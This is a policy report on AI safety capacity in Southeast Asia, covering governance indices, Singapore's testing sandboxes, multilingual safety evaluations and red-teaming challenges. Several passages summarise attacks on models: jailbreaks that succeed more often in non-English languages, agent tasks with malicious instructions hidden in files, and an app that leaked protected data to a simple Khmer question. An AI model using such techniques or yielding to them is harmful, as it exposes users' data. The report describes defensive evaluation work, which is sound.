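The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) comes closest to measuring AI safety and governance capacity. The conference is a Beijing-based organisation, and researchers from Beijing and Cambridge led the project. They used public documents up to the end of August 2026 to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each of 24 countries, such as whether it has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. Based on the answers, they placed each country in one of five tiers, from S down to D, on each of 22 indicators. They counted S and A as "relatively stable arrangements".

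| Indicator | Countries in the top two tiers, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Monitoring of risks | 16 |
| Safety research and risk modelling | 11 |
| Government's own organisation, resources and implementation | 7 |
| Sharing risk information and joint exercises across borders | 7 |
| Incident reporting | 6 |
| Control over deployment | 5 |

So governments have written rules and standards faster than they have learned to test systems, hear about failures or stop them. Thirteen of the 24 countries are rich, so a sample with more countries like Laos would presumably show even weaker results.

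The sample includes only four ASEAN members: Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam. The researchers chose not to publish an overall score or ranking for any country, and warned against reading the exercise as a judgement on one. That is reasonable because a "no" means only that they found no public evidence, so a ministry that does good work but publishes nothing could still get a "no".

The indicator for capacity building has a peculiar design. It rests on five questions:

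- Does the government or a public institution train people at home in AI safety or governance?
- Does the government run or pay for such training in other countries?
- Do public institutions publish guidance or teaching materials?
- Do domestic institutions offer tools, test data or platforms that others can use?
- Do they keep these things up to date?

A country reaches tier A only if the answer to each of the first four questions is yes, and tier S only if all five answers are yes. Suppose Vietnam trained its own officials very well, published good manuals, released a Vietnamese test set and updated everything each year, but didn't fund training in other countries. It would get a B, the same as a country that gave its officials one short course and put a handbook online. The indicator therefore partly measures whether a country is a donor, and it can't distinguish good domestic training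 from a token effort.

The rest of the index has similar gaps. One question is whether a country has established a national AI safety institute. The researchers looked for the answer in government founding documents, so an institute could count before it had tested anything, although the top tier also requires meetings, guidance and other outputs. None of the 130 questions covers the number of evaluators, the computing power they can use, their access to models or whether they can test in the country's own languages, which would matter far more to the Lao health ministry.

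The ASEAN Foundation's *AI Ready ASEAN* research covers students, educators and parents in ten member states. In Vietnam, almost 90% of students and about 82% of educators reported using generative AI, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *ASEAN unveils digital outlook, AI readiness research* (2026). Nearly two-thirds of the educators had taken an AI course, but only about a quarter of the students had received formal training, and both confidence and use were higher than basic understanding. The programme behind the research, which Google's charitable arm supports, says it has reached over 5 million people and trained more than 100,000 learners and 3,000 master trainers.

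These numbers are useful evidence of exposure. Bengio and colleagues' estimate that adoption is below 10% across much of Asia clearly doesn't describe Vietnamese students. But the survey doesn't measure whether Vietnam's health ministry could test a chatbot, and higher literacy scores would not mean that it could. The *ASEAN Digital Outlook*, which the foundation published alongside the survey, is more relevant because it covers governance and cybersecurity. It found uneven institutional capacity across the region.

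Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, publishes the best-known readiness index, which ranks governments on how prepared they are to use AI in public services. A government can rank high and still have weak safety capacity, since it can be very good at buying and deploying AI without being able to check it.

A more modest and more useful measure would count, for each country, the public employees who have run an AI evaluation from start to finish, the official languages with a private test set for at least one risky use, and the days between a reported incident and a decision about it. The first two numbers may well be zero for much of the region, but repeating the count a year later would at least show whether anything had changed.

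### Researchers and groups outside government

*AI safety governance, the Southeast Asian way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025) covers AI policy in all eleven Southeast Asian states and sets priorities for the next five years. The report, published in August 2025 by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, draws on six roundtables that AI Safety Asia (AISA), a non-governmental organisation, held with officials, companies, academics and civil society groups. It recommends that ASEAN harmonise national approaches and cooperate more on training, research and risk management. The persistent gaps it lists include missing national plans for managing AI risk.

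Chua and colleagues also argue that others can learn from the region, since its governments favour open-source development and models that work in many languages. The argument is reasonable but limited, because building a multilingual model takes different skills from finding out how it fails, and a country can be good at the first while having barely begun the second. Two of the three writers work for AISA, which organised the roundtables and has an interest in more safety work, so the recommendations are best read as the views of people who already care about the subject.

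Roundtables like these are good for introducing officials to people in other countries who have already dealt with the same problem. University groups make some of these introductions too. AI Singapore, a national research programme, has a governance team that is now part of the National University of Singapore's AI institute. AI Singapore's *Malaysia's Advancing AI Governance* (2026) describes a roundtable on adapting AI to local conditions that the programme held with Malaysia's digital ministry and the centre where Woo and Yeoh work. The Singapore AI Safety Hub does more technical work. It is collaborating with the Singaporean and South Korean institutes on AgentID, a tool for identifying and managing AI agents.

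Most of these examples are in Singapore or involve it, partly because AI there is well funded. The Singapore government has promised more than S$1 billion (about US$779 million) for public AI research through 2030, including a talent pipeline that runs from schools to university faculty. OpenAI has committed more than S$300 million to the country's AI sector, and Nvidia is opening a research laboratory there, according to IMDA's *Singapore Deepens AI Ecosystem with Global Collaborators to Accelerate Real-World Deployment* (2026). These investments give Malaysian and Vietnamese graduates who want to work on AI a reason to look for jobs in Singapore.

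It is harder to establish how many people move, and how many of them would otherwise have worked on safety at home, because spending shows demand for talent but not where that talent came from. Most of the new jobs are not in safety. When Anthropic opened its Singapore office in October 2026, its 12 local vacancies spanned sales, marketing, recruitment and finance. Nvidia's laboratory will work on robotics and efficient computing. A safety team in Kuala Lumpur is more likely to compete for engineers with a bank or software company that pays more.

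Singapore's neighbours can also gain from this movement. Singapore's institute runs workshops and red-teaming challenges for them, and IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* lists programmes to train a global pool of AI safety experts among its aims for working with foreign institutes. Someone who spends two years testing models in Singapore also learns things that nobody in Vientiane can currently teach her. A fellowship that sends a Lao engineer there could therefore be one of the cheapest ways to fill the gap at the health ministry, provided that the ministry has a post waiting when she returns, so that she doesn't take her skills to an employer outside Laos.

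## Testbeds

A ministry that has never tested a chatbot can learn by trying one in a testbed, a setting small enough to contain the mistakes. People use the word "testbed" for three very different things, though.

| Use of the word | What is on trial | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory sandbox | A product, and often a rule | How the product treats a limited group of real customers, and whether the rule helps them | Rare harms, or effects on people unlike those customers |
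| Pilot of a test method | A way of testing | Whether testers can find faults in real systems, and how much work it takes | How safe AI systems are in general |
| A whole region as a testing ground | Nothing, until somebody sets up a trial | That AI meets languages and customs there that developers' tests leave out | How often it fails, unless somebody collects the evidence |

As Woo and Yeoh argued, Southeast Asia's many languages are a good reason to test AI there. But the region becomes a testbed only when somebody decides who takes part, records what happens and can end the trial. When millions of Indonesians chat with a foreign model, its developer may learn a lot without their own government learning anything.

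Singapore's ambition is narrower. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) described the country's recent testing tools as part of an effort to establish its global reputation as an "AI safety testbed". A rich city-state can attract testing firms and refine their methods, but testing there can't replace testing in places such as a clinic in rural Laos.

### How a regulatory sandbox works

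The Datasphere Initiative (2026) counted 263 sandboxes in 93 countries, including 90 for AI in 39 countries. One example is Vietnam's fintech sandbox, which took effect in July 2025 and covers credit scoring, a common use of AI. A company needs a certificate from the central bank to take part, according to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins. Suppose a start-up wants to use phone records to decide who gets a small loan. The terms and numbers below are invented.

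1. **Entry.** The start-up explains its model to the central bank and shows how it will handle complaints. The certificate allows it 12 months and 5,000 borrowers.

2. **The rule.** Lenders normally have to check payslips, which street traders don't have. The central bank lets the start-up use phone records instead, for these borrowers only. (It might also find that the existing rule already allows phone records and simply say so in writing, which could be all the start-up needed.)

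3. **Monitoring.** Every month the start-up reports approvals, defaults and complaints by province. The central bank can stop new lending if defaults pass 8%.

4. **Exit.** The start-up gets an ordinary licence, changes its product or closes. If it closes, somebody still has to manage the outstanding loans, so the plan for closing belongs in the application.

5. **What the regulator learns.** Suppose 6% of borrowers default, compared with 5% on similar loans that required payslips. With 5,000 borrowers the margin of error is about 0.7 percentage points, so the new method probably is somewhat riskier, and the central bank can decide whether wider access to credit is worth it. But if only 100 borrowers come from a poor highland province and six of them default, the true rate there could be anywhere from about 2% to 13%.

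Even a well-run sandbox would miss some problems. A trial during a year of steady growth reveals little about defaults in a recession, and once many lenders use phone records, borrowers may learn what kind of phone use earns a loan.

### Singapore's testing tools

Singapore began with a framework that companies use to assess their own AI systems against 11 governance principles. IMDA released the framework, AI Verify, in 2022 for systems that classify or predict, such as loan-scoring models. According to the AI Verify Foundation, IMDA's non-profit subsidiary, IMDA extended AI Verify to generative AI in 2025 and published a document mapping it to the US NIST's framework, so that a firm operating in both countries can reuse some of its work.

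Project Moonshot is a separate tool for testing large language models and the applications built on them. The foundation released it as an open beta on 31 May 2024 (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *Singapore launches generative AI testing toolkit Project Moonshot*, 2024). It combines benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a scoring method) and red teaming. The software is open source, so a developer in Hanoi can use it without paying for a licence, though she may have to write the Vietnamese questions herself.

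Singapore also ran an early trial of test methods called the Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox. According to Baker McKenzie's *AI Verify Foundation and IMDA launch first-of-its-kind Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox*, the sandbox brought together model developers, application developers and outside testers to work out how to evaluate AI, including in culturally specific areas that existing tests covered poorly.

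### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

In February 2025 the foundation and IMDA launched a larger trial of test methods, this time on applications that organisations were using or about to launch. Each application had to contain at least one language model or multimodal model. A company other than the builder or deployer had to test the whole application, not just the model inside it.

The pilot matched 17 deployers from ten industries with 16 specialist testing firms from Singapore and eight other places, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. The applications tested included a hospital's tool for summarising medical reports, Changi Airport's visitor chatbot, and a bank's software for drafting emails to wealthy clients. Twelve of the 17 applications served an organisation's own staff, and in most cases a person reviewed or acted on the output.

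Deciding what to test was itself hard. Most deployers worried about accuracy, industry-specific rules and harmful content. Testers mostly built test sets for the particular use and rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except to check the content of public-facing applications. The report also advised checking an application's intermediate steps, since a wrong answer may come from a bad document search rather than from the model.

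Testers mainly used human reviewers or other language models to mark the answers. The report describes model judges as necessary at scale but recommends that people calibrate them. This approach could help the health ministry in Vientiane, where marking 2,500 chatbot answers would take clinicians about 167 hours. If a model marked them all and two clinicians rechecked 250, the clinicians would need only about 17 hours. But a judge that reads Lao badly may miss the same errors as the chatbot, and rechecking 250 answers would reveal this only if the errors were fairly common.

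The pilot provides good evidence about how testing works in practice but almost none about how safe such applications are, because the deployers volunteered and the report gives no overall failure rate.

Afterwards the participants asked for common standards, accreditation of testers and cheaper tools. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, they wanted two testers who examined the same system to reach the same result. The request suggests that nobody could yet count on this.

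### What changed by 2026

The pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025. Unlike in the Vietnamese example, IMDA does not relax any rules or give approval at the end. Under the rules in the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), an application must add something new to what the foundation already knows about testing. The foundation tries to find the deployer a tester, who may charge for the work, and testing takes up to three months. Regulators can observe unless participants refuse. Afterwards, the participants publish a case study on their methods and difficulties, but the test results stay between the deployer and tester unless one of them asks to share them.

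By May 2026 the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors and 12 places, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). That total evidently includes the pilot, since the foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) lists 17 cases from 2025 and 13 from 2026. The permanent programme therefore added 13 in about ten months. These include a hospital chatbot that helps junior doctors look up treatment guidelines, a chatbot for children's emotional support and an accounting application that uses AI agents.

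The most informative case for the rest of the region comes from Thailand. The technology arm of Kasikornbank has an AI assistant, Jingjai, that answers employees' questions about insurance and other financial benefits. Vulcan, a testing firm, ran 1,276 test cases on it in English, Thai, a mixture of the two, and Thai typed in Latin letters. The AI Verify Foundation's *Jingjai* reports that attacks in Thai succeeded slightly more often than attacks in English. Attacks in romanised Thai succeeded less often, but only because the assistant did not fully understand the questions. The assistant handled questions about the monarchy and the border dispute with Cambodia well but showed bias against people from rural Thailand.

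The Thai-English difference may be partly chance. Vulcan ran 319 test cases in each form of language. If about 10% of attacks succeeded, the Thai and English rates would have to differ by nearly five percentage points to make chance an unlikely explanation, or somewhat less because Vulcan used the same attacks in each language. The case study gives no rates and acknowledges the limited sample. Vulcan also sells software that guards against such faults, so it has some interest in finding them. The finding about romanised Thai is more persuasive because it rests on a closer look at what the assistant had understood, and it gives other testers reason not to mistake incomprehension for safety.

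The work also took little staff time. Fewer than three people at Vulcan spent about two weeks on it, and two people at the bank's technology arm spent about four. A ministry could probably staff a similar project, provided it could find Thai-speaking testers.

Singapore has acted on several of the participants' requests. In January 2026 IMDA published a Starter Kit with voluntary guidance on testing applications for five main risks, one more than the draft covered. A second kit, for AI agents, followed on 14 October, with guidance to examine what an agent does throughout a task as well as its final output. The foundation accredited its first five testing firms the same day, for one year each, as AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reported.

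All five (AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC, Resaro and Vulcan) had already worked in the pilot or the sandbox, and together they took part in 18 of the 30 cases. Experience is a sensible qualification, but the AI Verify Foundation also consulted industry when it designed the scheme, so some firms may have helped shape the standard by which it judged them. The foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* makes clear that accreditation covers a firm's competence in particular kinds of testing and doesn't guarantee that a system it has tested is safe. A good next step would be to have two accredited firms test the same application without seeing each other's findings, then compare their reports.

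### Sandboxes in Malaysia and Vietnam

Malaysia uses the word "sandbox" for several unrelated programmes. The country's Securities Commission named six companies as the first participants in its sandbox for capital markets, according to The Vibes' *SC unveils first participants in Malaysia's capital market regulatory sandbox* (2025). A separate National Regulatory Sandbox produced six guidelines in 2025, according to a press release from Futurise (2026), the company that delivered them. Neither programme is only for AI.

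The science ministry's "AI sandbox", a partnership with Nvidia, is mostly a programme for start-ups and skills. It aimed to help create up to 900 AI start-ups by 2026, as ANA Press' *Malaysia Eyes Creation of 900 Startups by 2026 via AI Sandbox Program* reported. Meeting that target would not show whether the start-ups' products were safe.

Malaysia's planned AI governance bill would add a sandbox specifically for AI. The July consultation paper proposed a central AI authority and duties that grow with a system's risk, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026). Such an authority could run a regulatory sandbox because, unlike the AI Verify Foundation, it would have rules to relax.

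Vietnam already has AI rules that a sandbox can relax. A decree under its AI law set up a voluntary sandbox on 1 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Decree implementing Law on Artificial Intelligence including guidelines for controlled testing* (2026). Vietnam does not appear to have published how many firms have joined, and the scheme is probably too new to judge. Banking has its own sandbox under a different decree, so an AI lender may first have to work out which one applies.

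### From Singapore to Cambodia

Suppose a hospital in Phnom Penh wants a chatbot like the one Changi General Hospital had tested in the sandbox. Junior doctors in Singapore use that chatbot to search the guidelines of SingHealth, a local hospital group. Can the Cambodian hospital rely on the test?

The hospital can reuse the method, including the list of risks, the way of checking doses and perhaps the software, but not the score. Cambodian doctors may follow other guidelines, stock other medicines and ask their questions in Khmer or a mixture of Khmer and English. Any of these differences could raise or lower the error rate, and the hospital can't tell which from a good score in Singapore. The Thai case suggests another danger, since a chatbot that barely understands Khmer may refuse so many questions that it looks cautious. The hospital should therefore check that the chatbot understands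 ordinary questions before counting its dangerous answers.

So the sandbox has covered some of the shared cost of testing, but Cambodia still faces the cost of adapting the test. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, puts Cambodia at an early stage of developing and using AI, so Cambodia may struggle to find people to do this work. Singapore's rules could make it harder. The foundation made testing in Singapore one of the criteria when it planned to cover part of the testers' fees, and accredited firms must commit to doing business there, which a small Khmer-speaking testing firm might find difficult. If Singapore wants its methods to spread, it could waive these conditions for ASEAN's poorer members at little cost.

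### A sandbox that publishes nothing

A regulator could attract 40 firms to a sandbox and hold two conferences about it without ever publishing a finding. The firms might improve their products, and the regulator might learn a good deal in private. But a hospital choosing between two of those products would know no more than before, and a neighbouring country facing the same choice would have to start again.

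Singapore does much better than this because its case studies describe methods that others can copy, though they don't show how often the applications failed. Even IMDA may not know, because under the sandbox's confidentiality rule it sees results only when a participant agrees to share them. The case studies also leave some deployers unnamed, such as a "multinational insurer" and a retailer. And because the count of 30 applications matches the number of published case studies, readers can't tell whether any deployer dropped out after a bad result.

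A reasonable argument for confidentiality is that few banks would volunteer if competitors could read about their chatbots' failures, and that detailed results can help attackers. Pooled figures would avoid most of this problem. The foundation could require each tester to report, in confidence, whether it found a serious fault in each category of risk, and then publish the totals. If it reported, for example, that 11 of 30 applications disclosed data they should have protected (an invented figure), other deployers would learn what to check without any company being singled out.

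### Who bears the risk

Suppose a foreign company wants to try a chatbot for depressed teenagers on 20,000 users, and one user in 1,000 comes to serious harm. If half of those 20 people would win $200,000 each in the courts of the company's home country, it should expect to pay $2 million. In a country where only one in 50 would win anything, and then only $5,000, it should expect to pay $2,000, a thousandth as much for the same amount of harm. These numbers are invented, but companies do have an incentive to run tests where they would pay less for harming people.

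The core of the exploitation objection to testbeds is that people in a poorer country carry the risk of an experiment, while the company takes the data home and sells the improved product elsewhere. Medical researchers use the term "ethics dumping" for a similar practice, in which a sponsor moves a study to a place with weaker protections. A government eager for investment may even advertise its light rules.

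The usual reply is that people in the region will get the product anyway, so refusing a trial only means that nobody tests it there. How well this argument works depends largely on whether the trial examines a risk people already face or puts new people at risk. It works well for a case like Jingjai, where the bank's employees were the intended users and hired testers carried out the attacks. It works badly for the teenagers if the company would otherwise have launched only at home, because the trial creates their exposure.

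Supporters of testbeds usually offer three safeguards: consent, local control of data and published results. Consent means that participants know the product is experimental and can refuse without losing anything they need. A patient whose only alternative is no care has much less choice than one who can see a nurse instead. Consent is also impractical in public places, because nobody can get a signature from every pedestrian. In Singapore's Punggol district, eight companies planned to test robots for jobs such as delivery, cleaning and security patrols, according to ASEANTechSec's *Singapore announces new AI partnerships and robotics testbed at ATxSummit 2026* (2026). People there have to rely on safety limits and a place to complain instead.

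Local control of data could mean that a hospital or public agency in the host country keeps the conversations and test questions, and that the company needs separate permission to train on them. This protects participants' privacy and gives the country bargaining power. But the company needs to see failures to fix them, so the agreement has to let it examine individual faults. Publishing the results, including those of trials the company abandons, would at least let the host country learn from trials that put its people at risk.

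None of the three would compensate an injured teenager. The host government could require the company to provide insurance or a deposit before the trial starts, and let a local body pay claims from it. If the company had to set aside $2 million, and the local body paid claims as generously as the courts in its home country, the trial would no longer be cheaper abroad. A single small country that asked for this might lose the trial to a neighbour, so ASEAN's members have a good reason to agree on the same minimum terms.

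## Shared evaluation across languages and borders

A chatbot that is safe in English may be unsafe in Khmer, and nobody can tell without testing it in both. Few governments in Southeast Asia could run these tests on every model their citizens use, so Singapore and several partners have tried to share the work.

### How a multilingual safety test works

1. **Choose the harms.** Testers decide what to look for, such as help with violent crime, and write down what an acceptable answer is. These definitions don't always suit another country. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, described a ten-language test in which one question was meant to show whether a model would help break copyright. The Canadian team pointed out that the poem in question, T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, is out of copyright in Canada.

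2. **Write or translate the prompts.** Locally written prompts fit a country better, while translated ones are easier to compare. But translation can change the test. In Malay, a prompt about forging handwriting became one about copying it, which sounds more innocent. Machine translation into Cantonese kept slipping into Mandarin, so a native speaker had to edit it heavily.

3. **Collect the answers.** Every language should get the same version of the model and the same settings, preferably several times over, because a model can answer one question differently on different days. A model that knows a language poorly may reply in another one or produce nonsense. One model in the same test answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English. Nonsense rarely harms anyone, so it can raise a safety score unless testers count it separately.

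4. **Judge the answers.** Native speakers can do this, or testers can use another language model as a cheaper judge, which may share the tested model's weakness in Khmer.

5. **Compare the rates.** Testers work out the share of unsafe answers in each language and whether chance could explain the difference. Where translators and markers are scarce, tests tend to be smaller and real differences are easier to miss. The Cantonese team, for example, translated only part of the question set.

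### What a weak judge does to the result

Suppose testers put 300 prompts to a chatbot in English and the same 300 in Khmer. It gives 18 unsafe answers in English (6%) and 36 in Khmer (12%). The standard error of the difference, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance, is

√(0.06 × 0.94/300 + 0.12 × 0.88/300) ≈ 0.023

or 2.3 percentage points. The gap of 6 points is therefore about 2.6 standard errors. If the chatbot were equally safe in both languages, chance would produce a gap this large only about 1% of the time.

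If an automated judge catches every unsafe English answer but misses 30% of the unsafe Khmer ones, it flags about 25 of the 36, and the measured Khmer rate falls to 8.4%. The gap between the languages shrinks to 2.4 points, or about 1.1 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time, so the testers would probably report no clear difference, even though Khmer speakers are getting twice as many unsafe answers.

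| Judge | English | Khmer | Gap | Standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate in both languages | 6% | 12% | 6 points | 2.6 |
| Misses 30% of unsafe Khmer answers | 6% | 8.4% | 2.4 points | 1.1 |
| Misses 30% of unsafe answers in both languages | 4.2% | 8.4% | 4.2 points | 2.1 |

The last row shows that a judge distorts the comparison much less if it is equally inaccurate in both languages. Using more prompts doesn't correct the distortion. With 1,500 prompts per language, the measured gap would be about 2.5 standard errors and so look real, but testers would still estimate it at 2.4 points instead of 6.

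Local human judges are the obvious remedy, and a test of this size would take little of their time. At two minutes an answer, one Khmer speaker could mark all 300 in ten hours. This makes more sense than rechecking only 100 of the 275 answers that the automated judge passed, which would take a third of the time but find only about four of the answers it wrongly passed, and by chance could easily find two or six.

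Human annotators also make mistakes. Vij and colleagues noted that annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw a prompt again, and only one person marked the Telugu answers. Having two people mark each Khmer answer independently would bring the total to 20 hours, plus time to discuss disagreements.

### The joint tests of 2025

The international network of AI safety institutes, in which Singapore is the only ASEAN member, has published reports on three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in November 2024, and Singapore led a multilingual round in February 2025. In a July 2025 round on AI agents, Singapore led the work on fraud and data leaks, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks. The second and third reports list every member of the network except the United States as a participant.

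| | Multilingual round | Agent round (fraud and leaks) |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu | English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin, Telugu |
| Models tested | Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both open-weight | A larger closed model and a smaller open-weight one, unnamed |
| Material | Over 6,000 newly translated prompts on five kinds of harm | 156 tasks in each language |
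| Automated judges | One | Two |
| Average result for each model | 85.1% and 73.7% of answers acceptable | About 46% and 23% of tasks passed |

In the multilingual round, safeguards in other languages were generally a little weaker than in English, by up to about 10 to 15 percentage points. They were weakest against jailbreaking (attempts to make a model ignore its safeguards). In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

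The automated judge disagreed with human markers on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. In the Khmer example, missing 11 unsafe answers out of 300 was enough to hide the gap, though the judge would disagree with an accurate human on less than 4% of answers. The errors in the real test were therefore large enough to matter, although some may have cancelled out. Most often, the judge accepted an answer because it gave a warning, even though the tested model then provided the harmful information. Japanese has plenty of training data, so a shortage of it can't fully explain the errors.

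Malay was the only language native to Southeast Asia in the test. Singapore's team found that the models usually understood it but sometimes drifted into Indonesian or English. The models also sometimes refused a request and then fulfilled it in the same answer. The figures for all ten languages come from a single run, mostly with few markers. Vij and colleagues also withheld which of the two models got which score, so a ministry could use the report to learn how to test models but not to choose between these two.

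The agent round then omitted Malay and included no language native to the region. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how testers gave each agent a task and simulated tools, such as a mock email program, and marked every step as well as the outcome. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless but had a malicious instruction hidden in a file, or were vague enough for a careless agent to send private data to the wrong person.

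The low pass rates reflect agents' difficulty operating tools as well as unsafe behavior. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks failed because the agent couldn't operate a tool, so a pass rate of 23% doesn't mean that the agent did something dangerous in the other 77%.

The agent round also showed no consistent pattern across languages. This is weak evidence that none exists, because with 156 tasks and pass rates around 40%, a gap of less than about 11 percentage points between two languages could plausibly be due to chance. Translation added more noise, since the agent failed if the translator changed a person's name in the task but not in the tool that looked the person up. The two judges' verdicts also differed from people's, usually by being too lenient. Depending on the language, they differed on 15% to 36% of tasks for one judge and 23% to 41% for the other, with the highest rates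 in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

### Two test environments in 2026

The network seems to have published no joint test since then. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues looked for one in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (November 2026) and found none. However, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller test that Singapore and South Korea ran together.

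The 12 tasks were ordinary office and customer-service work, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival or processing a refund, and nobody was trying to trick the agents. The risk was that they would pass on a password or read records they didn't need. None of the three agents handled every task both correctly and safely, and they often mishandled data in tasks they completed successfully.

The two institutes agreed on the scenarios but built their test environments separately, so if an agent leaks data in both, a quirk of one team's software is a less likely explanation. They also dealt with a problem from the earlier round. An agent that fails to send an email can't leak anything in it, so they marked the safety question "not applicable" in those cases and counted them. The same approach would help when testing in Lao or Khmer, where a model may not understand the request.

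### The red-teaming challenges

In November 2024, IMDA gathered 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology in Singapore. They came from nine Asian countries, five of them in ASEAN (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam). According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), the specialists looked for cultural stereotypes in four models: Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, Aya and Singapore's SEA-LION. They had to behave like ordinary users, and they tested the models once in English and once in their own language. Another 308 people joined an online round in December.

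Before the event, each country's team chose the biases it worried about most. Vietnam's team ranked geography first, because of stereotypes about northerners and southerners, while the Malaysian and Singaporean teams ranked race first and religion second. One model, asked to write a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners, gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name. A tester in Europe might not notice these stereotypes. Flattering stereotypes could also get past the models' safeguards, for instance when a user asked where a country's prettiest people lived.

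Participants in Singapore flagged 2,209 answers as biased, and annotators agreed that 1,335 of them were. The annotators accepted 49.2% of the flagged answers in English and 67.2% of those in regional languages. IMDA took this as a sign that safeguards may be weaker outside English, but warned that the participants' language skills and other factors could have affected the result.

The percentages cover only answers that a participant already considered biased, so they can't show how often an ordinary user would encounter bias. Some of the 18-point gap between the English and regional-language answers could also come from stricter annotators, because staff affiliated with IMDA marked the English answers, while an annotator from each country marked the regional-language ones. Having the same bilingual people mark both sets would have ruled this out. The examples of bias are more useful than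 the percentages because testers can turn them into prompts for later models.

The second challenge, in 2026, tested whether simulated apps would reveal data they were supposed to protect. It involved more than 80 people from 14 countries, including every ASEAN member except Timor-Leste, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). Apps tended to leak data faster in languages their builders hadn't tuned them for. One participant needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to get the data out of an app in English, but got it at once in Khmer with a simple question. This was one person testing one app, and if she tried English first, she may have learned something that helped her in Khmer. Cambodian developers can still use her approach as a simple check on their own products, by asking for protected data in Khmer.

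### Benchmarks for the region's languages

Challenges like these take a lot of people, so they are hard to repeat for every new model. A benchmark is easier to rerun. The best-known one for the region is *SEA-HELM* (Susanto, Hulagadri and colleagues, 2025), which initially covered Filipino, Indonesian, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. Safety is one of its five parts, and the others cover standard language tasks, chatbot-specific skills, linguistics and culture.

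*SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) used an updated version of the suite with more languages, broader coverage of culture and better statistics. Native speakers take part in every stage of building the datasets, and the prompts are in the language under test. The suite adjusts scores for guessing. On a test with four options, a model that guesses gets 25%, so a score of 40% would count as about 20 out of 100. The suite then combines the task scores into a score for each skill, then one for each language, and finally a regional average.

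That average makes models easy to compare, but it is a poor measure of their safety. If the five parts counted equally, a model with 80 points on four of them and 40 on safety would average 72, ahead of one with 70 on everything. A health ministry should look up the safety score in its own language and ignore the overall ranking. AI Singapore develops both SEA-LION and SEA-HELM, so it evaluates its own models. The public leaderboard reduces this conflict of interest, but an outside team should still check the safety results.

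*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) deals only with safety. Its items are in seven Southeast Asian languages, each paired with an English version, and native speakers from the relevant countries wrote or checked all of them. One of its three parts covers safety topics common around the world, and the other two cover risks specific to the region. The benchmark tests safeguard models, the filters apps can use to block harmful questions or answers. A good result shows that a filter recognises harm in Thai or Vietnamese, but not that the chatbot behind it would behave well if the filter failed.

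In 2026, researchers used it to test SEA-Guard, a family of filters designed for the region, alongside commercial filters from companies including Google and OpenAI. *SEA-Guard* (2026) also tested filters on unchecked Google Translate versions of English prompts. A filter might do well on that set because Thai translated from English is easier for it than Thai that people write themselves, so the locally written benchmark deserves more weight. The researchers had to test images with English-only benchmarks, so a Burmese meme whose insult depends partly on the picture remains largely outside these tests.

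### How much of the language gap remains?

*All Languages Matter* (2023) examined the safety of ChatGPT and other models of the time across languages, when most multilingual research was about performance. The best-documented gaps since then also involve old models. The multilingual round and IMDA's first challenge both tested models from 2024, which developers have since replaced several times. Even Adan and colleagues, writing in late 2026, relied on research from 2024 and 2025 when they stated that models produce more harmful content in languages with little data.

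The 10 to 15 point gap from the multilingual round is therefore not a reliable description of current frontier models, though a gap may persist. The 2026 challenge found weak protection in apps, and an app can have weaker protection than the model it uses if its builders have tested their own instructions and filters only in English. In GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, an IMDA official warned that many safety evaluations still focus on English while companies increasingly deploy AI in languages such as Thai and Khmer.

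The gap has probably narrowed for the most capable models in the larger languages, but the joint tests can't show by how much, because each used different models, prompts and marking rules. To measure the trend, a tester would have to give successive models the same private set of questions and have the same people mark a sample of old and new answers together, without knowing which was which. This work would be dull but cost little, and governments could use the results to decide whether to spend more on language tests or move on to something else.

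### What states have to share

Common formats are the easiest part of shared evaluation. Without them, if a chatbot gives 12 unsafe answers and 60 incomprehensible ones to 300 prompts, a country that counts incomprehensible answers as safe would report 4% unsafe answers, while one that excludes them would report 5%. In April 2026, Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, an international standard for benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI (Enterprise Singapore, *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, 2026). A standard could settle how to count such answers, but evaluations in Khmer would still need Khmer speakers.

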